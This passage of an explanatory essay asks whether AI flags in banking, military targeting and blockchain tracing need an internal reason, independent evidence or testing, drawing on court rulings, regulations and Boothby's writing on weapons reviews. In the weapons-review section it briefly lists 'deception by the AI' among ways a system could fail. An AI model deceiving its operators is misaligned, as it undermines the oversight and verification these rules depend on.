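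The case for relying on a track record assumes that someone has observed the results. Medical trials count deaths and recoveries, which happen whether or not the doctors were right, but banks and armies often never learn whether a flag was right.

If a model is right about 90% of the customers it flags, one flagged customer in ten is innocent, and knowing the model's accuracy doesn't help that customer contest the flag. Telling the customer which payment caused concern would let them respond, and doing so doesn't require explaining the model's weights.

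A model can also be right for reasons that stop holding once people act on its output. Rich Caruana and colleagues built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The most accurate, a neural network, ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This matched the records, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the ranking to decide who could go home would have sent away patients who needed that care to survive. A test on past patients would not have revealed the danger, because those patients had received the usual treatment. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

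Defenders of track records can reply that the network correctly predicted who would die under existing care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different purpose. They would use each model only for the exact task on which someone has tested it. This would have protected the asthma patients if someone had noticed that predicting deaths was a different task from deciding who needs a bed, and reading the model is one way to notice that. A bank could make a similar mistake if its model learned that accounts with a bad history were safe, when they only looked safe because staff had been holding their payments.

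A reason that people can read from the model itself is most valuable when nobody can run the test that would expose a fault. For example, someone who can see that a vehicle detector relies on the ground beneath the vehicle can predict that it will fail in a country where the ground looks different, even without images from there. But without tests in new conditions, it is also hard to check whether a post hoc explanation is faithful to the model.

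### Boothby's questions

William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, raises the same problem for weapons in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026). He asks whether acceptable test results can justify using a system whose method is unknown. The system may have reached the right answers in testing for the wrong reasons, and the same logic could later produce a "disastrously wrong" answer.

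He leaves that question open, but he expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree. They might set a minimum level for each use of AI, depending on how harmful a mistake would be. He suggests that a decision to use a nuclear weapon might require a ten on a scale from zero to ten.

No amount of testing can justify absolute confidence in an AI system's output. By the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as 0.1% after 3,000 tests without an error, and that limit applies only to conditions like those in the tests. An explanation can't justify absolute confidence either, because a system whose reasoning everyone understands may still be working from a false report. If a decision requires absolute confidence, it can't be based on an AI system's output.

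Boothby acknowledges that people make mistakes too, and that mistakes probably become more likely as the pace of war increases. But he suggests that people can identify and understand a human error and learn from it. When an AI makes a mistake, it may be impossible to find out what went wrong, at least in time, so nobody can learn from it or assign responsibility.

Investigators can ask an analyst why she approved a target and may learn that she trusted an old label, but people also invent reasons for their decisions afterwards without realising it. A model has one advantage over a human witness, which is that investigators can run it again on the same image, change one detail and see whether the output changes, but only if someone has kept the model and its inputs. At Minab, officials could trace the error to an old database entry and an unconnected note from 2019 because both records still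 existed. Learning from the mistakes of either people or models therefore depends heavily on keeping records.

### What banks have to show

From 2011, the main American guidance on bank models was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced that letter and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The replacement, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or unsafe practices.

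The guidance describes good validation as reviewing the model's design, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and continuing to monitor it. Evaluating the theory behind a model may be important in some cases, but in others it may be more practical to use "interpretability measures" or compare the model with others. The guidance does not require a reason for each flag. Banks seldom learn the real outcomes of laundering alerts, so a bank can follow the guidance and still know little about what share of laundering its model catches.

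The new definition of a model excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A rule that flags any account receiving more than $10,000 probably wouldn't count as a model, but a classifier that replaced it would. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, such as a language model that drafts suspicious activity reports, although the regulators expect banks to apply their own controls to these systems. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators plan to ask the public for information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

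A supplier's trade secrets don't excuse a bank from checking a product. The Federal Reserve accepts that the bank may not receive the code, data or methodology, but says it is good practice to understand the product's design and development data and to monitor its performance.

The dispute between the online bank bunq and the Dutch central bank was instead about how bunq checked its customers. Bunq relied on data analysis where other banks asked customers questions, and the central bank objected. In October 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal largely ruled for bunq. It held that Dutch law set the result a bank had to achieve but left room in how to achieve it, and that the central bank hadn't shown that bunq's way of establishing the purpose of an account broke the law. The tribunal sided with the central bank on some other points.

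The ruling means that a Dutch supervisor can't reject a bank's method merely because it is new. It doesn't give banks permission to act on flags they can't explain, and a bank that chooses its own method has to be able to show that the method works.

### European rules for people who are flagged

The EU Court of Justice addressed unexplained flags in June 2022 in *Ligue des droits humains*, a case brought by a Belgian human rights group. It concerned a law under which governments compare airline passengers' booking data with databases and "pre-determined" criteria to find possible terrorists and serious criminals. The judgment cited figures from 2018 and 2019, when human reviewers rejected at least five out of six people the automated process had flagged, so its precision was at most about 17%.

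The court upheld the law but interpreted it narrowly. It held that the requirement for pre-determined criteria rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention and review. It also reasoned that opaque AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had produced a match. It would then be hard for a human reviewer to check the match or for the passenger to challenge it in court.

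It is less clear whether the ruling bars a neural network whose weights stay fixed after training. Such a network doesn't change its own criteria, but its matches would be just as hard for reviewers to understand. The court also said passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, so that they can decide whether to sue. Authorities needn't reveal the criteria at that stage. If the case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the evidence. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at risk.

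A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the court ruled that this entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce her result. A complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it, but telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be.

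The last option is a counterfactual explanation. The court also held that trade secrets do not automatically override the right. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the secrecy claim against the right.

This right is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that a score can count as such a decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily. A flag that an investigator properly examines may fall outside the right. Countries can also restrict access to information to protect criminal investigations. Only individuals have the right, so the furniture importer couldn't use it if it is a company.

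The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, most of which applies from July 2027, bears more directly on the importer's problem. It allows banks to use AI when they check customers, but a person must be meaningfully involved in any decision to refuse or end a business relationship. The customer can obtain an explanation of an automated decision and challenge it, except in relation to a suspicious activity report.

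The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has limited effect here. It places its heaviest duties on uses it lists as "high-risk", such as assessing people's creditworthiness, but that list specifically excludes systems that detect financial fraud and doesn't mention banks' monitoring for money laundering. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't cover an army's target detector or an intelligence agency's classifier.

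Developers of systems that count as high-risk must test their accuracy and design them so that users can interpret the output and oversee the system. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses.

### Intelligence reports and strikes

Intelligence Community Directive 203, the source of the ODNI standards on uncertainty and alternative explanations, requires American intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources, data and methods, separate evidence from their own assumptions, and argue logically. An analyst who writes only that a model marked a building doesn't meet these requirements, but she could meet them without knowing how the model works if she reports its error rate and age and bases her judgement on other records.

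The law of armed conflict mostly concerns the target. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to do everything feasible to verify a target before they attack. If they are in doubt about whether a school is in military use, they must presume it isn't. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but it accepts the duties of distinction and precaution as binding custom.

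To meet the duty to verify a target, a commander needs evidence about the building that the model flagged. Recent images and reliable reports of who uses the site could be enough, even if the commander doesn't understand the model. A full explanation of how the model works wouldn't be enough if the only support for the flag was an unchecked database entry.

The protocol also requires states to review whether using new weapons would break the law, and the United States carries out such reviews under its own policy. Explanation matters more at this stage because the reviewer has to predict how a system will behave in future attacks. Boothby argues that testers must reproduce the kinds of data and tasks the system will meet in use, and should also assess whether it will reliably warn its operator when it isn't working as designed. He adds that they need a complete list of what could make it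 fail, including hacking, bias and deception by the AI. Nobody can be sure that such a list is complete for a black box.

In Boothby's view, a commander may generally assume that equipment issued by the state is lawful if she uses it within the limits set by the review. But she still has to verify each target.

Pentagon policy goes somewhat further than the law. Its ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, required systems to be "traceable", meaning that relevant staff should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and that its data sources, design and documentation should be open to audit. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons applied these principles to AI in weapons and required realistic testing. Neither document required a reason for each detection. The directive covers weapons, so it may not apply to software like Maven that only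 proposes targets to people. The department's leaders can change both policies without a vote in Congress.

### Blockchain tracing in court

A US criminal court considered Reactor, proprietary software with no established error rate from the tracing company Chainalysis, when prosecutors relied partly on it in their case against Roman Sterlingov. They accused him of running Bitcoin Fog, a service that mixed customers' bitcoins together to hide where they came from. Sterlingov allegedly used it to launder $400 million, according to Money Laundering Watch's *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024).

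Reactor is a different kind of black box from a neural network, because it traces payments largely with heuristics that people can state. Bitcoin's public ledger records every payment under addresses instead of names. If two addresses jointly fund one payment, the software normally assumes that they have the same owner, because the payment required the secret key to each. This assumption fails when strangers combine their payments. Other heuristics use patterns in how a service handles its money, or information from outside the ledger.

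An expert report described the behavioural heuristics to the defence, but the government treated the finer details as sensitive. According to an explanation quoted by the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, these details covered "exactly how" the software weighed each heuristic and what would stop it from grouping an address with others. Criminals who knew this could change their behaviour to avoid detection. Because the reason was missing due to secrecy in this case, the court could address the problem through controlled disclosure.

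Chainalysis's expert couldn't give a statistical error rate for the software, and the defence argued that the method was unproven. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. The Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision lists a known or potential error rate among the factors a judge may consider, along with testing, peer review and general acceptance, but no single factor is decisive. The trial judge admitted the testimony in February 2024, and the jury convicted Sterlingov soon after. He received a 150-month sentence, according to *Operator of ‘Bitcoin Fog’ Sentenced to More Than 12 Years in Prison*, a notice from the US Attorney's Office.

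When a court admits evidence, it lets the jury hear it after the defence has had a chance to attack it, but it doesn't establish that the evidence is correct. Even perfectly clear heuristics can group the wrong addresses together, so a jury can't easily judge how much weight a match deserves without knowing how often such matches are wrong.

A federal appeals court upheld Sterlingov's conviction on 25 September 2026. Keely (2026) reported in *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* that the judges found the forensic evidence linking him to the service sufficiently reliable. The ruling isn't necessarily an endorsement of Reactor. The May hearing was mainly about whether prosecutors had shown that the service operated in Washington, according to index.vn's *Bitcoin Fog Appeal Tests DOJ Theory*. The dispute at the hearing over error rates seems to have concerned the FBI's separate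 analysis of overlapping internet addresses.

Police can use weaker evidence earlier in a case. Norton Rose Fulbright's *When blockchain analytics meet the Daubert test* notes that a search warrant requires only probable cause, a different standard from *Daubert*. It cites an appeals court that had never held that evidence supporting a warrant must always be admissible under *Daubert*. A blockchain trace might therefore justify searching a suspect's computer even if a judge would exclude it at trial.

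### What each rule requires

The rules divide roughly as follows. "Evidence" here means support for the particular flag that doesn't depend on understanding the model.

| Rule | Reason inside the model | Evidence | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve guidance, 2026 (not binding) | One option in validation | Not covered | Yes, including against real outcomes |
| US suspicious activity reports | No | Yes | No |
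| EU passenger data ruling, 2022 | Yes, criteria that people can understand | Yes, through human review | Regular review of the criteria |
| EU ruling on automated decisions, 2025 | Yes, in a form the person can understand | No | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses from December 2027 | Enough for users to interpret the output | No | Yes |
| Intelligence Community Directive 203 | No, but analysts must describe their methods | Yes | No |
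| Law of armed conflict, for each attack | No | Yes | No |
| Law of armed conflict, for new weapons | Not expressly | No | Usually needed for the review |
| Pentagon principles and weapons directive | General understanding, not for each flag | Not covered | Yes |
| US expert testimony, Rule 702 | The method must be reliable | Yes, sufficient facts | Relevant but not always required |

Only the two EU rulings clearly require, for the benefit of the person affected, something close to the model's internal reason. Both concern cases where a government or company uses a score against someone who can't otherwise tell what to dispute. Rules for reports, strikes and trials put more weight on evidence, because a reader, commander or jury has to judge what happened.

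A bank can meet one of these requirements and still fail another. Its validators might show that the model outperforms the old rules, which would help with an American supervisor, but an investigator couldn't file those results as grounds for suspecting the importer. She might thoroughly document the two firms' shared ownership and still be unable to tell a European customer what would have changed an automated refusal.
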